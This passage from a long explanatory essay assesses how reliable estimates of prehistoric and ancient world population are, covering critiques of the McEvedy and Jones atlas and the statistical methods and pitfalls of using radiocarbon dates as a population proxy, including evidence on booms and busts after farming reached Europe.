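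The estimate for 10,000 BC is far less certain but matters less here. Growth before AD 1 averages 0.051% a year if the starting population was 1 million, and 0.028% if it was 10 million. Both are below the later rate of 0.061%, so the atlas's figures still show growth accelerating across this tenfold range. Raising the AD 1 figure by 50%, however, removes the acceleration. An error in that figure has a large effect because the period after AD 1 is much shorter, and because a higher figure raises the calculated growth rate before that date and lowers it afterwards.

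Kremer considered whether McEvedy and Jones might have bent their numbers towards an exponential curve. He thought this would count against his theory, because exponential growth is growth at a constant rate. That would be true if they had placed AD 1 on the exponential curve from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 425 million in 1500, which passes through 231 million in AD 1. But their estimate for AD 1 is 170 million, well below the curve, so their choice produced acceleration, whatever they intended.

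The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted in a comment on Garfinkel's essay that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for AD 1 would be enough to undo the acceleration, and that the real error could easily be much larger. He still thought, for other reasons, that growth had probably accelerated over the long run. Losing the evidence from AD 1 removes one of the few quantitative reasons for believing that growth sped up between the start of farming and 1500, though it doesn't show that growth was constant.

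### Errors that do not average out

Economists who use the atlas know that its figures are rough. They usually defend using it by appealing to classical measurement error, which is random noise unrelated to the true value. Noise of this kind in the outcome variable of a regression makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them. In an explanatory variable, it shrinks the estimated effect of that variable towards zero. In either case, the noise shouldn't create a strong relationship where none exists.

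The errors in the atlas are non-classical, meaning they depend on the true values. McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below a million to the nearest 100,000, those between 1 and 10 million to the nearest 250,000, and those between 100 million and a billion to the nearest 5 million. Larger countries therefore have larger errors. When Guinnane simulated the digits that rounding had removed, the error was significantly correlated with population in 72% to 94% of the simulations, depending on the year and on his assumptions. Without a model of these errors, nobody can tell in which direction they will bias a result.

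Rounding can badly distort estimates of a small country's growth. The atlas puts Portugal's population at 900,000 in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, a 39% increase. Guinnane calculates that the unrounded increase could be anything from 19% to 58%, even if the underlying guesses are right. Rounding matters little for world totals, since rounding 170 million to the nearest 5 million changes it by 1.5% at most. Copied growth rates and a preference for smooth curves distort world totals much more. Those errors are also non-classical, and they don't cancel out across countries.

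Some economists have made things worse by splitting the atlas's regions into countries. McEvedy and Jones divided Africa into only 12 regions, but Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian's 2011 study of the potato had 47 African countries. Guinnane calls the extra countries "hard clones", because every country from the same region has to grow at the same rate. The two main ways to divide a region's population are to assume that each country had the same share as in 1950, or that every country had the same population density. For 1500, the second method gives Malawi about a fifth as many people as the first, and Côte d'Ivoire almost three times as many.

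Guinnane tested both methods on the United States, where the answer is known. He pretended to know only the populations of four large regions between 1900 and 1960, along with each state's area and its population in 1970. For 1900, the median error was 20% with fixed shares and 44% with equal densities. Fixed shares give poor estimates for states like California, whose share of the West's population rose from 34% in 1900 to 57% in 1970. Nunn and Qian's data start in the year 1000, which leaves much more time for the populations of countries in the same region to diverge.

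Their study asked whether the arrival of the potato from the Americas increased population in the Old World. They compared countries with more and less land suitable for potatoes, before and after the crop became widespread in the eighteenth century, and found that population rose more where potatoes grew well. Guinnane ran their main regression again without some of the clones:

| Countries included | Estimated effect | Standard error |
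|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0325 | 0.0116 |
| All except African clones | 0.0296 | 0.0172 |
| No clones from any continent | 0.0575 | 0.0209 |
| No African countries | 0.0207 | 0.0184 |

Without the African clones, the potato's estimated effect hardly changes, but its standard error rises by about half and it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When the clones from every continent are left out, the effect is larger and significant again. These results don't show that the potato had no effect. Some of the apparent precision came from treating clones as separate countries, and the result depends heavily on which clones are included.

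Guinnane also reran Ashraf and Galor's study, in which three quarters of the countries in the Western Hemisphere are clones. Their main result, a link between an early start in farming and dense population, stayed significant without the clones, but the estimated size of the effect changed dramatically. The link may well be real, but its strength is much less certain.

### What rough totals can support

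McEvedy and Jones were open about their guesswork. They wrote in their introduction that they hadn't just pulled figures out of the sky, then added, "Well, not often." They described their curves as a sort of null hypothesis and wrote that consistency between them "provides comfort rather than proof". But they left words like "about" and "perhaps" out of the text because they found them tedious to read, so many of the numbers look firmer than they are. Guinnane most harshly criticizes the economists who downloaded the figures without reading the book.

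There is also a reasonable argument that very long spans can tolerate very bad data. England, one of the best-documented countries, is a useful check. These are the growth rates that Guinnane compares for England and Wales:

| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% a year | 0.50% a year |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

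The atlas completely misses the stagnation of the late seventeenth century, but its errors in individual half-centuries cancel out over the full 150 years. Both series average growth of about 0.23% a year, so the atlas is adequate for someone who needs only the long-run average.

This reassurance extends to ancient times only for conclusions that hold even if the totals are badly wrong. McEvedy and Jones thought that their methods usually gave an answer that was "fairly certain within an order of magnitude". That is enough to show that population grew far more slowly in antiquity than in the twentieth century. If the starting population in 10,000 BC were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, average growth up to 1500 would still be between about 0.02% and 0.06% a year, compared with nearly 2% in the 1960s. But accuracy within an order of magnitude is far from enough to show that growth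 sped up within the farming era, because that conclusion fails if the total for AD 1 is too low by a little over a third.

Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, points out that ancient China and Rome conducted censuses. In the atlas, these two empires have 57% of the world's people in AD 200, so more than half of the total has some connection to an actual count. But a census isn't much help if historians disagree about how to read it or whom it left out. McEvedy and Jones give the Roman Empire 46 million people at its height, while some recent estimates go up to 70 million. The difference is an eighth of their world total. The Americas had no such counts. Early twentieth-century estimates of the population north of Mexico City before European contact ranged from 1.2 to 18 million, and decades of research have narrowed this only to between 1.2 and 6.1 million.

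Ashraf and Galor's simpler defence was that no better source covered so many countries over two thousand years. That was probably true, but it doesn't make the figures accurate enough for every purpose. Some economists have adapted to the problem, including Louis Putterman and David Weil, who combined the atlas's figures for 1500 into 11 large regions because they considered the country figures too noisy.

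### New curves through old figures

Researchers still fit curves to these tables. In *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2025) assembled 193 values for world population between 10,000 BC and 2023. Their sources included McEvedy and Jones, the Census Bureau, Wikipedia and the data company Statista. They smoothed the data by replacing each value with one from a short curve fitted to the values around it. When they plotted the growth rate against population, they found that the rate rose roughly in a straight line with population from about AD 700 until the mid-1960s and has fallen since.

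A smoothing filter can reduce scatter between sources, but it can't remove an error they share. Several of the patterns Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska describe already appear in the atlas. They find that growth became 4.6 times faster around 4700 BC, and growth in the atlas also speeds up sharply after 5000 BC. They report a plateau of 190 to 200 million people between 100 BC and AD 500, which they connect with the Roman Empire and its dependence on slave labour. McEvedy and Jones give 190 million for AD 200, 400 and 500. Biraben's series has no such plateau, because its population falls by a fifth over the same three centuries.

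Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska warn that estimates of early population need constant revision as historical, archaeological and genetic research advances, and this applies to their own result too. Adding more values and smoothing them better won't settle whether growth accelerated before 1500 while the underlying numbers are still the same guesses. Guinnane thinks better figures are possible, even for somewhere like Poland in 1400, but that finding them may take essentially archaeological methods.

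## How radiocarbon dates are turned into population curves

Counting radiocarbon dates has the widest reach of the archaeological methods for estimating past populations. John Rick, an archaeologist studying early Peru, argued in 1987 that, other things being equal, "more occupation produced more carbon dates". More people light more fires, eat more animals and put up more buildings, so they leave more charcoal, bone and wood to date.

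Rick knew that the number of radiocarbon dates depends on more than population size. The amount of datable material each person leaves can change, much of it rots or washes away, and archaeologists choose what to dig and date. *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates* (Crema 2022) reviews these problems and what researchers have done about them since.

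The method spread quickly in the 2010s, partly because the data already existed. Excavators had paid for the dates, usually to find out how old a site was, and others could reuse them for free. Global databases such as p3k14c, published in 2022, and XRONOS now combine dates from many collections. For example, *Towards understanding human–environment feedback loops* uses 418 dates from 199 sites in the Atacama Desert, taken from older databases that p3k14c has since absorbed.

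### Dating a single sample

Living things take in carbon from their surroundings, including a little of the radioactive form, carbon-14. When they die they stop taking it in, and the carbon-14 left in them halves every 5,730 years. A laboratory measures how much remains and calculates a radiocarbon age. The method works back to about 55,000 years ago.

Measuring the carbon-14 left in a sample would give its calendar age directly if the atmosphere had always contained the same proportion of carbon-14. That proportion has varied with solar activity, the Earth's magnetic field and the movement of carbon between air and ocean. Heaton (2022) explains in *Non-parametric calibration of multiple related radiocarbon determinations and their calendar age summarisation* that scientists correct for this by measuring carbon-14 in objects whose age they know from other evidence, mainly tree rings for the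 last 13,900 years and corals, stalagmites and sediments before that. These measurements give a calibration curve, which lists the radiocarbon age to expect for each calendar year. The current standard for the Northern Hemisphere is IntCal20.

Calibration converts a radiocarbon measurement into a probability spread over calendar years. For each year t, a program calculates how likely the laboratory's measurement X would be if the sample came from that year:

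weight(t) = (1/s) × exp(−(X − m(t))² / 2s²)

Here m(t) is the radiocarbon age that the calibration curve gives for year t, and s combines the laboratory's error with the curve's own uncertainty. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives probabilities. Archaeologists usually write the results in cal BP, or calibrated years before 1950, so 6,000 cal BP is about 4050 BC.

Because the calibration curve wiggles, a single radiocarbon measurement can fit several separate stretches of time. Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, give the example of a sample with a radiocarbon age of 2,141 ± 30 years, which could easily date from around 2,280 or 2,100 cal BP. Its probability distribution therefore has more than one peak, even though the sample comes from a single moment.

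### Adding up the dates

Researchers begin by discarding dates that are too imprecise. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly collected 7,986 dates from Wyoming and Colorado and dropped the 86 with errors above 300 years. *Widespread population decline in South America correlates with mid-Holocene climate change*, a study of 5,450 dates, set the limit at 200 years. It also calibrated seashells separately, because the ocean contains old carbon that makes shells look several centuries older than they are.

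Some sites have far more dates than others. In EUROEVOL, a European database, one site has 184 dates, while more than half of the 4,213 sites have only one. To stop a few well-funded excavations from dominating the curve, researchers often use binning. They add up dates from the same site that fall close together in time (within 200 years in the South American study) and scale the total to count as a single date.

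Binning makes the curve track the number of occupied sites, so a village that grows from 50 people to 500 within one bin still counts once. Contreras and Meadows (2014), in *Summed radiocarbon calibrations as a population proxy*, object that this contradicts Rick's premise. Zahid and colleagues instead gave every date equal weight, which keeps the premise but makes the curve easier for heavily dated sites to distort.

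In the last step, the researcher adds up, for each calendar year, the probabilities that each of the dates belongs to that year. If 40 dates each have a 0.5% chance of belonging to 5,000 cal BP, the total for that year is 0.2. Plotting the totals gives a summed radiocarbon curve, also called a summed probability distribution, or SPD. If the premise holds, a year in which the curve is twice as high as in another had about twice as many people, though a single height has no meaning on its own.

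### Allowing for lost material

Older remains have had longer to decay, erode or disappear under later building. This taphonomic loss makes early populations look too small and growth look too fast. Crema describes an extreme case in which a shrinking population could leave a record that appears to show exponential growth.

The archaeologist Todd Surovell and colleagues estimated the loss from radiocarbon dates on volcanic deposits. The number of eruptions doesn't depend on how many people were alive, so a shortage of old deposits is a sign of how much material time has destroyed. Zahid and colleagues used the resulting formula, in which t is the age in cal BP:

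N(t) = 5.726 × 10⁶ × (t + 2176.4)^(−1.3925)

N(t) is the relative number of dates that would survive from each year if people had always produced the same amount of material. Dividing the summed curve by N(t) removes the estimated effect of loss. The last column of this table shows how fast the record of an unchanging population would seem to be growing at each date:

| Age (cal BP) | N(t) | Apparent growth per year |
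|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 8.6 | 0.009% |
| 10,000 | 11.7 | 0.011% |
| 6,000 | 20.4 | 0.017% |
| 2,000 | 52.0 | 0.033% |

Between 13,000 and 6,000 cal BP, N(t) rises by a factor of about 2.4, which averages ln(2.4)/7,000, or about 0.012% a year. Zahid and colleagues found the same difference in their data for Wyoming and Colorado, where estimated population growth was 0.041% a year with the correction and 0.053% without it.

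They describe the growth rate as not very sensitive to the correction, and Crema lists their study among several in which the correction made a negligible difference. But the difference of 0.012 points is more than a quarter of the corrected rate and four times that rate's stated margin of error, 0.003 points. Over the full 7,000 years, the corrected curve rises about 18-fold and the uncorrected one about 41-fold.

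The correction matters even more for determining whether growth accelerated. The apparent growth rate in the table is 1.3925/(t + 2176.4), which is proportional to N(t) raised to the power 1/1.3925, or 0.72. This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent of 0.72. If the formula is right, a constant population would leave a radiocarbon record that looks hyperbolic. Tests for acceleration that use radiocarbon dates therefore have to correct for loss, and an error in the correction could create apparent acceleration or hide real acceleration.

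The formula is a global average, and not everyone accepts it. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* therefore analyses both corrected and uncorrected dates, and does the same for counts of dated sites. If all four versions agree, the correction can't be responsible for the result. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't help when the versions disagree.

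### Comparing the curve with simulations

Even a population that grew at a constant rate would leave a bumpy curve. To judge whether the bumps reflect real changes in population, researchers compare the curve with others simulated from a null model, a simple assumption about how the population changed. Stephen Shennan and colleagues introduced the standard version of this test in 2013.

Zahid and colleagues used steady exponential growth as their null model. They fitted an exponential curve to the dates from 13,000 to 6,000 cal BP and drew as many random calendar dates from it as there were dates in the real sample. They then converted each calendar date into the radiocarbon age that a laboratory would have reported, including a realistic error, and calibrated and summed the results like real data. They repeated this 1,000 times and found the band that contained 95% of the simulated curves.

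The real curve fell outside the band of simulated curves often enough to reject perfectly steady growth. It stayed within a factor of 1.25 of the exponential trend about half the time, and within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time. Some of the largest spikes, such as those around 9,500 and 12,700 cal BP, occurred where the simulated curves also varied a lot, so the calibration curve probably caused them.

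No real population grows at exactly one rate for thousands of years, so with enough dates the test will reject any simple null model. A low p-value may mean only that the database is large. Researchers also usually test only one growth rate, often estimated from the same data, so rejecting it doesn't rule out exponential growth at a different rate.

The choice of null model also affects what counts as a collapse. If a population grows and then levels off at its carrying capacity, it will eventually fall below the band around an exponential curve, which keeps rising. A careless reader might then report a population bust even though the number of people never fell. This would be a serious mistake, since the shape of early growth is what is in dispute.

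Heaton and colleagues go further and argue that the test can only accept or reject the null model as a whole. They simulated 50 samples that all dated from between 2,100 and 2,050 cal BP. The summed curve spread well beyond those years, with extra peaks around 2,300 and 1,950 cal BP. If a real curve fell below the simulated band at 2,300 cal BP, a researcher might conclude that there were fewer people then than the model allows, even though the model has no people at that date.

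### False peaks and small samples

The calibration curve creates false features in a predictable way. Where it is flat, samples from several centuries have almost the same radiocarbon age, so each sample's probability spreads across all those centuries. The best-known flat stretch, the Hallstatt plateau, runs from about 800 to 400 BC. Where the curve is steep, probabilities bunch together and make a spike. Collecting more dates doesn't help, because the distortion affects all of them in the same way.

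Calibration can badly mislead researchers who compare regions. Crema and Shoda (2021), in *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*, point out that calibration alone can make summed curves from different continents peak at the same time. Someone who didn't know this might attribute the shared peak to a change in the world's climate.

Researchers usually deal with the calibration effect by smoothing the curve. They take a moving average, or repeatedly pick one possible calendar date for each sample and blur the picks into a smooth line. Crema thinks this helps discourage people from reading too much into the details, especially over periods shorter than 500 years. But smoothing hides the calibration effect without removing it, and can also erase real events. That loss matters little when studying growth over several millennia, but a lot when looking for a plague.

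Small samples create peaks and troughs too. Contreras and Meadows tested how much this matters by simulating the Black Death. They started from an estimate that Europe's population fell from 87 million in 1310 to 67 million in 1415 and didn't regain its earlier peak until about 1550. They assumed that the number of dates followed population perfectly, with no material lost and no bias in what archaeologists dated, and drew samples of 200, 1,000 and 2,000 dates from the years 1000 to 1700.

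With 200 dates, random variation dominated the curves, and the main peaks in one sample were missing from most of the others. In an example with 1,000 dates, the curve dipped around 1450, but it seemed to show two separate crashes, around 1300 and 1420, and no return to the old population level. Even with 2,000 dates, the Black Death was far from obvious. The method did better with the Basin of Mexico, where the population rose sharply in the fifteenth century and then collapsed after the Spanish arrived. It showed both the rise and the collapse, but with the wrong timing and size.

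Few real studies have as much data as these simulations. Contreras and Meadows found that most published studies had 0.5 to 1.5 dates per calendar year, but dividing these among regions often left 0.1 or fewer per region. Shennan and colleagues' study of Europe had 13,658 dates over 6,000 years, or 2.3 a year. Its regional curves had 0.04 to 0.23 a year after binning, compared with 2.9 in the largest Black Death simulation.

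Crema replies that the number of dates needed depends on the size and length of the population change, although a widely cited guideline recommends at least 500. A small sample can reveal a large, lasting change, but detecting a brief dip may require thousands of dates. Contreras and Meadows concede that dates may reveal a rapid increase after the adoption of farming, though they think the number and size of sites already show this.

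The simulation is strong evidence against reading every dip in the curve as a famine or an epidemic, but much weaker evidence against using radiocarbon dates to measure growth over five thousand years. A 23% fall in population like the Black Death's would change average growth over that time by only about 0.005 percentage points a year, even if the population never recovered.

### Budgets, soils and ways of living

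Archaeologists don't choose samples at random. They are often most interested in when a culture arrived or disappeared, so they may date the oldest and youngest material at a site and skip the material in between. They may also avoid the Hallstatt plateau, where a date is unlikely to be precise. Contreras and Meadows suggest that the number of dates from a region may reflect how its economy has done over the last 30 years better than it reflects the region's population in prehistory.

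Crema points out that if archaeologists are especially keen to date the first farmers, there will be extra dates from the start of farming. Researchers already expect population to rise then, so they are unlikely to suspect that the extra dating caused the peak. Binning helps if the extra dates come from a few sites, but not if archaeologists have looked harder for early farming sites everywhere.

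A better remedy would be to compare dates from research projects with dates from rescue excavations. Archaeologists carry out rescue excavations before construction, so the locations depend more on where building is planned than on what they want to study. When Crema wrote his review, nobody had built this distinction into a population model. Nearly all studies still relied on dates that others had collected for different purposes.

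Soil and burial customs can distort a local record in ways that a global loss formula won't correct. Contreras and Meadows warn that where bone decays quickly, the number of dates might follow the popularity of cremation instead of the number of people. Comparing settlements, cemeteries and monuments can help, since a real change in population should affect all of them. Large databases may also average out some local differences, but Contreras and Meadows consider it unrealistic to assume that this happens everywhere.

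The hardest problem is that the amount of datable material people leave may change even when their number does not. A group that moves camp every month leaves more hearths in more places than one that stays put. When scattered farms merge into a single village, the number of occupied sites falls even if the population stays the same. If the number of dates per person doubled over 3,000 years, apparent annual growth would rise by 0.023 percentage points, more than half of the 0.041% that Zahid and colleagues measured. In many places, settling down was part of the shift to farming, the change economists care about most, so this error could easily arise there.

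Researchers can reduce the problem by counting one well-defined kind of event, such as the building of houses. The number of people per house can still change, but that is easier to study than the number of people per piece of charcoal. However, the sample is much smaller than in Rick's approach, which uses a vague mixture of events to get more dates.

Dates may also partly measure economic activity. The Atacama study treats them as a product of how intensively people used the land and how much energy they consumed, as well as a guide to population. This would be less of a problem for an economist interested in total output than for a demographer, but it would make it harder to use dates to test the Malthusian claim that extra output went to extra people.

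### Objections to summing

Some critics object to the sum itself, whatever the quality of the dates. The resulting curve doesn't separate how many events there were from how precisely they are dated. Crema illustrates this with two periods. Ten dates certainly belong to the first, and 100 dates each have a 10% chance of belonging to the second. Both sums are ten, so the curve is flat. But the second period has only a 13% chance of containing exactly ten of the dated events, with a 42% chance of more and a 45% chance of fewer.

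Summed curves are too spread out, and the usual way of adding error bars doesn't fix this. Researchers draw new samples from the curve, sum them again and see how much the results vary, but summing again spreads the curve out further. In Heaton and colleagues' 50-year example, the resulting 95% range missed both the true distribution and the original summed curve. They conclude that archaeologists should stop using summed curves altogether.

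Crema doesn't go that far, but he agrees that nobody should rely on judging a summed curve by eye or run ordinary regressions on it. A dispute about Rapa Nui (Easter Island) shows why. In 2020 Mauricio Lima and colleagues fitted several growth models directly to a summed curve and found most support for one in which carrying capacity changed with the environment. They took this as support for the theory that the islanders had ruined their own surroundings. Robert DiNapoli and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a method that allowed for calibration and sampling error, and found that they couldn't distinguish between the models using the dates.

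He defends the wider approach mainly by arguing that these faults belong to particular ways of analysing dates, and that better ways exist. Whether dates follow population closely enough depends on the region and period, so neither success nor failure in one database shows whether the others are reliable, and every new curve needs its own checks.

### Fitting growth models to the dates themselves

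The newer methods skip the summed curve and ask how well a proposed population history explains the individual dates. Suppose a model predicts that a share p(t) of all dates should come from year t. If calibration gives a particular date a 40% chance of being from 3,200 cal BP and a 60% chance of being from 3,201 cal BP, its probability under the model is

0.4 × p(3200) + 0.6 × p(3201)

The model's likelihood is the product of these probabilities across all the dates. A computer can then search for the growth rates that maximize this likelihood.

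Adrian Timpson and colleagues applied this approach in *Directly modelling population dynamics in the South American Arid Diagonal*. They represented population as a series of straight lines joined at hinges, and chose the number of hinges using a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. Their chosen model for this dry belt of South America had three lines, showing rapid early growth, a very slight decline from 10,821 to 7,055 years ago, and then growth of 0.58% per generation, or roughly 0.02% a year. Their software, documented in *Package 'ADMUR'*, can also include taphonomic loss in the model, so researchers don't have to correct the curve beforehand.

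Crema and Shoda developed a Bayesian version, which combines the dates with prior knowledge about growth rates. For example, researchers can treat biologically impossible rates as unlikely from the outset, which helps when there are few dates. In their exponential model, the probability that a sample dates to i years after the start is proportional to (1 + r)^i, where r is the annual growth rate. The program estimates r and the samples' calendar ages together, so each date helps to narrow down the others. Crema and Shoda used the method to estimate when growth changed on the Japanese island of Kyushu after rice farming arrived, and it can also estimate the uncertainty in that timing.

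Crema later compared several methods on simulated data with a known growth rate, using samples of 50 and 500 dates. Ordinary regression on the summed curve missed the true rate for both samples. Its margin of error was also almost the same for 50 dates as for 500, because it treats every calendar year as a separate observation. The margins of error from Timpson's method and the Bayesian method included the true rate and were suitably wider for the smaller sample.

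These methods share a weakness because they can only compare the shapes that the researcher proposes in advance, and the best of those may still be a bad model. A researcher who compares only exponential growth and growth that levels off won't learn from the comparison that the population crashed three times.

Heaton and colleagues try to avoid this by treating dated events as a Poisson process, meaning that events happen at random but at an average rate that can change. In their model, the rate is constant between jumps, and the program estimates how many jumps there were and when they happened. It repeatedly uses its current estimate of the rate to improve the calibration of each sample, then uses the improved dates to update the rate, adding, moving or removing jumps. The method favors few jumps unless the data suggest otherwise.

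One test used 171 events simulated from a process with four jumps. The program put the most weight on four or five jumps and located them correctly. The summed curve for the same data showed a deep collapse around 2,750 cal BP that was not in the simulated process. In another test, with 40 dates from the 50-year burst, the program correctly placed the start at around 2,100 cal BP but put the end 10 to 50 years too late, because the calibration curve made the later years almost as plausible.

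The jumps need careful interpretation in studies of economic growth. A jump here is a sudden change in the number of dates per year, whereas a step change is a lasting change in the growth rate. When Heaton and colleagues simulated smooth exponential growth, the program followed it well, but with a series of small jumps whose spacing mostly reflected the program's starting assumptions. A researcher who took those jumps for real events would wrongly conclude that a steadily growing population had changed suddenly several times. Timpson's hinged lines are a more direct way to find out when a growth rate changed.

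None of these methods can correct for biased samples. If archaeologists dated too many early farms, even a perfect estimate of how the number of dates changed will be misleading about population, and Heaton and colleagues warn that no automatic procedure can fix this. Crema and Bevan (2020), in *Inference from Large Sets of Radiocarbon Dates*, and others have released free software that makes the statistics easy to run, so judging where the dates came from is now the harder part.

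### What dates cannot measure

Radiocarbon dates give only relative population. A region that grew from 1,000 people to 2,000 and one that grew from a million to two million could have identical curves. To get absolute numbers, a researcher needs at least one reliable figure from elsewhere. In 1992, Tom Dye and Eric Komori estimated absolute numbers by working backwards from historical censuses, using growth rates from radiocarbon dates. Any error in the growth rate compounds over time. If the true rate is 0.04% a year and the estimate is 0.05%, the estimated population 5,000 years before the census will be about 40% too low.

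Radiocarbon dates can't supply a reliable world population total. Suppose two regions always had equal populations, but one had ten times as many dates because its government was richer. A combined curve would mostly follow the richer region. Weighting each region by its true population would correct this, but those figures are missing. A continental curve can also hide opposite trends, such as growth in the north and decline in the south.

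Zahid and colleagues compared their growth rate of 0.041% a year with world estimates from HYDE, which imply 0.043% a year between 12,000 and 2,000 cal BP. They considered the close match an important check because HYDE doesn't use radiocarbon dates. But HYDE's early figures are largely McEvedy and Jones's guesses. The match shows that the guesses and the dates are compatible on average over a long period, and it can't validate either.

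Finally, the method stops working for periods close to the present. Once a society leaves coins, inscriptions or written records, archaeologists can use them to date its remains more cheaply and precisely, so they send fewer samples for radiocarbon dating. The curve then falls even if the population is growing fast. This happens at different times in different places, which makes recent periods especially hard to compare across regions. Surovell's loss formula also covers only the period before 1,000 cal BP, or about AD 950. Researchers therefore mostly cannot use the method to study the centuries just before industrialisation, when Kremer's theory predicts the fastest growth of the pre-industrial era.

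## What radiocarbon dates show about the shift to farming

If farming permanently raised the growth rate, radiocarbon curves should become and stay steeper where people took it up. Archaeologists have read the curves in two main ways, and neither fits this pattern. In one reading, forager and farming populations both grew by about 0.04% a year for thousands of years. In the other, populations surged after farming arrived and then crashed, often within a few centuries.

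### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Zahid and colleagues estimated that the population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041% a year from 13,000 to 6,000 cal BP, when people there lived by foraging. Other radiocarbon curves gave similar rates for North America (0.05%), Australia (0.04%) and Europe, where farming was spreading. The researchers concluded that farming had not raised long-run growth, and that 0.04% was close to an equilibrium rate for people everywhere during most of the last 12,000 years.

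The growth rate varied widely within that period. Over a century or so, the population could grow or shrink at more than ten times the long-run average rate.

Such a low average growth rate is also hard to maintain. Using death rates from modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculated that growth of 0.04% requires 4.11 births per woman. One extra child for every 25 women, or 4.15 births per woman, would double that growth. Skeletal evidence suggests that women had about two more children each after the shift to farming. If long-run growth stayed the same, deaths must have risen by almost exactly enough to offset the extra births.

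Erick Robinson, one of the study's authors, told the news site WyoFile that the result was "pretty mind blowing". In a commentary on the study, the anthropologist Robert Bettinger asked why farming spread if farming populations grew no faster than foraging ones.

That puzzle depends on how similar the growth rates were. The North American rate has a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points either way. Over 7,000 years, growth of 0.02% a year multiplies a population by four, and growth of 0.08% multiplies it by 270, so populations with very different histories would be treated as having grown at the same rate.

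Europe is also a poor test of farming because its long-run trend starts well before farming did. In *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013) fitted an exponential curve to dates from 10,000 to 4,000 cal BP. In the 12 regions they examined most closely, farming began around 6,700 cal BP on average, more than halfway through that period. Their trend also combines population growth with the better survival of recent remains. By the loss formula Zahid and colleagues used for Wyoming and Colorado, survival alone would add about 0.016% a year over those six thousand years.

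Wyoming and Colorado may be an unusual baseline too. Zahid and colleagues measured growth only over the stretch where the curve was clearly rising. Between 6,000 and 3,000 cal BP the curve levelled off and then fell, either because growth slowed or because people moved away. If they had included those 3,000 years, average growth would have been below 0.03%. Part of the early growth probably also came from people filling land they had only recently reached, so it is weak evidence of how fast long-settled forager populations grow.

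The only check from outside the radiocarbon record was HYDE, whose early population figures are largely guesses. Dropping HYDE doesn't change the result for Wyoming and Colorado, which comes from the dates alone. But without it, the evidence for the claim about people everywhere comes from only three continents, and none of it from Asia or Africa.

### Booms and busts in western Europe

Shennan and colleagues used 7,944 dates to compare the 12 regions with the European trend. In ten of them, the population rose significantly above the trend after farming arrived and later fell back to it. The table gives the first such boom in each region, in cal BP.

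| Region | Farming begins | First boom | Length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhône valley and Languedoc | 7,700 | 6,770–5,750 | 1,020 |
| Rhineland and Hesse | 7,400 | 7,410–6,500 | 910 |
| Southern Germany | 7,400 | 7,150–6,900 | 250 |
| Central Germany | 7,400 | none | – |
| Paris Basin | 7,200 | 7,160–6,190 | 970 |
| Scotland | 6,000 | 5,920–5,470 | 450 |
| Danish islands | 6,000 | 5,910–5,050 | 860 |
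| Ireland | 6,000 | 5,730–5,480 | 250 |
| Scania (southern Sweden) | 6,000 | 5,730–5,430 | 300 |
| Jutland | 6,000 | 5,640–5,300 | 340 |
| Southern England | 6,000 | 5,600–5,300 | 300 |
| Northern Germany | 6,000 | none | – |

The boom began almost as soon as farmers arrived in the Rhineland, but about 900 years after they arrived in the Rhône valley, where a smaller rise may have accompanied their arrival. In most regions, Shennan and colleagues found signs that the population at some point declined by an amount comparable to the 30–60% that historians estimate for the Black Death. The populations of Scotland and Ireland fell well below the trend. In the Paris Basin, a crash began shortly before 5,000 cal BP and lasted about a thousand years.

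A population can return to trend without shrinking, because the trend itself rises. But at 0.04% a year, the trend rises by only about 13% in three centuries, so a population that was far above it and returned that quickly must have lost people. Over the thousand-year booms in the Paris Basin and the Rhône valley, the trend would have risen by half, so a long plateau could explain more of the return. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*, a later study of regional growth rates, has the same problem. It found two European booms between 8,200 and 7,200 years ago, separated by a period of almost no growth that looked like a bust once the researchers removed the long-run trend.

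Shennan and colleagues found more than one boom and bust in most regions. This is a good reply to the suspicion that archaeologists had simply dated too many of the first farms, which would create one peak at the start of farming. The pattern also followed two separate expansions, into central Europe about 7,500 years ago and into the northwest about 1,500 years later, so a single century of decline across the continent couldn't explain both.

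Within the northwest, however, the regions aren't independent cases. Five of the six booms there ended between 5,480 and 5,300 cal BP. Farming had reached all of these regions at about the same time, so they could have run into similar problems at similar times, but a shared shock or a shared fault in the data would produce the same pattern. The samples are also small: Scania had 281 dates for four thousand years, and Contreras and Meadows found even 2,000 dates too few to show the Black Death clearly. Their simulated population fell by only 23%, though, so some of the declines in Shennan's regions should have been easier to detect.

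Some people may have moved instead of dying. Farmers leaving the Paris Basin for Britain, for example, would lower the Paris Basin's curve and raise Britain's. This can't be the usual explanation, since the curves for Ireland, Scotland and southern England rose and fell roughly together.

Climate did not seem to be responsible either. Shennan and colleagues compared the curves with seven climate records and found no convincing relationship. They also noted that Jutland, Scania and the Danish islands have almost identical weather today, yet the islands' population followed a different course. They suspected causes within farming itself, such as exhausted soil or dependence on a few crops. They looked for regular cycles, which might have supported this idea, but found none.

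Later work mostly supports the pattern, at least for individual regions. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that in most regions, the population typically boomed after the first farmers arrived and declined within a few hundred years, with further booms and busts into the Bronze Age. Population still trended upward over the long run. For central Europe, the Complexity Science Hub's *Population has not only grown* places the decline 300 to 500 years after the first settlement and reports that people abandoned some regions almost completely.

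*Tracing long-term demographic changes* instead estimates a continuous rise in population in central Europe and southern Scandinavia, with no steep fall afterwards. The main increase comes in the late fourth and early third millennia BC, about when Shennan and colleagues' combined curve for western Europe crashes. The two studies cover different areas, and combining regions that peak at different times can hide their declines. But the conflict is a reason not to treat a Europe-wide collapse as settled.

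### Crops without an immediate boom

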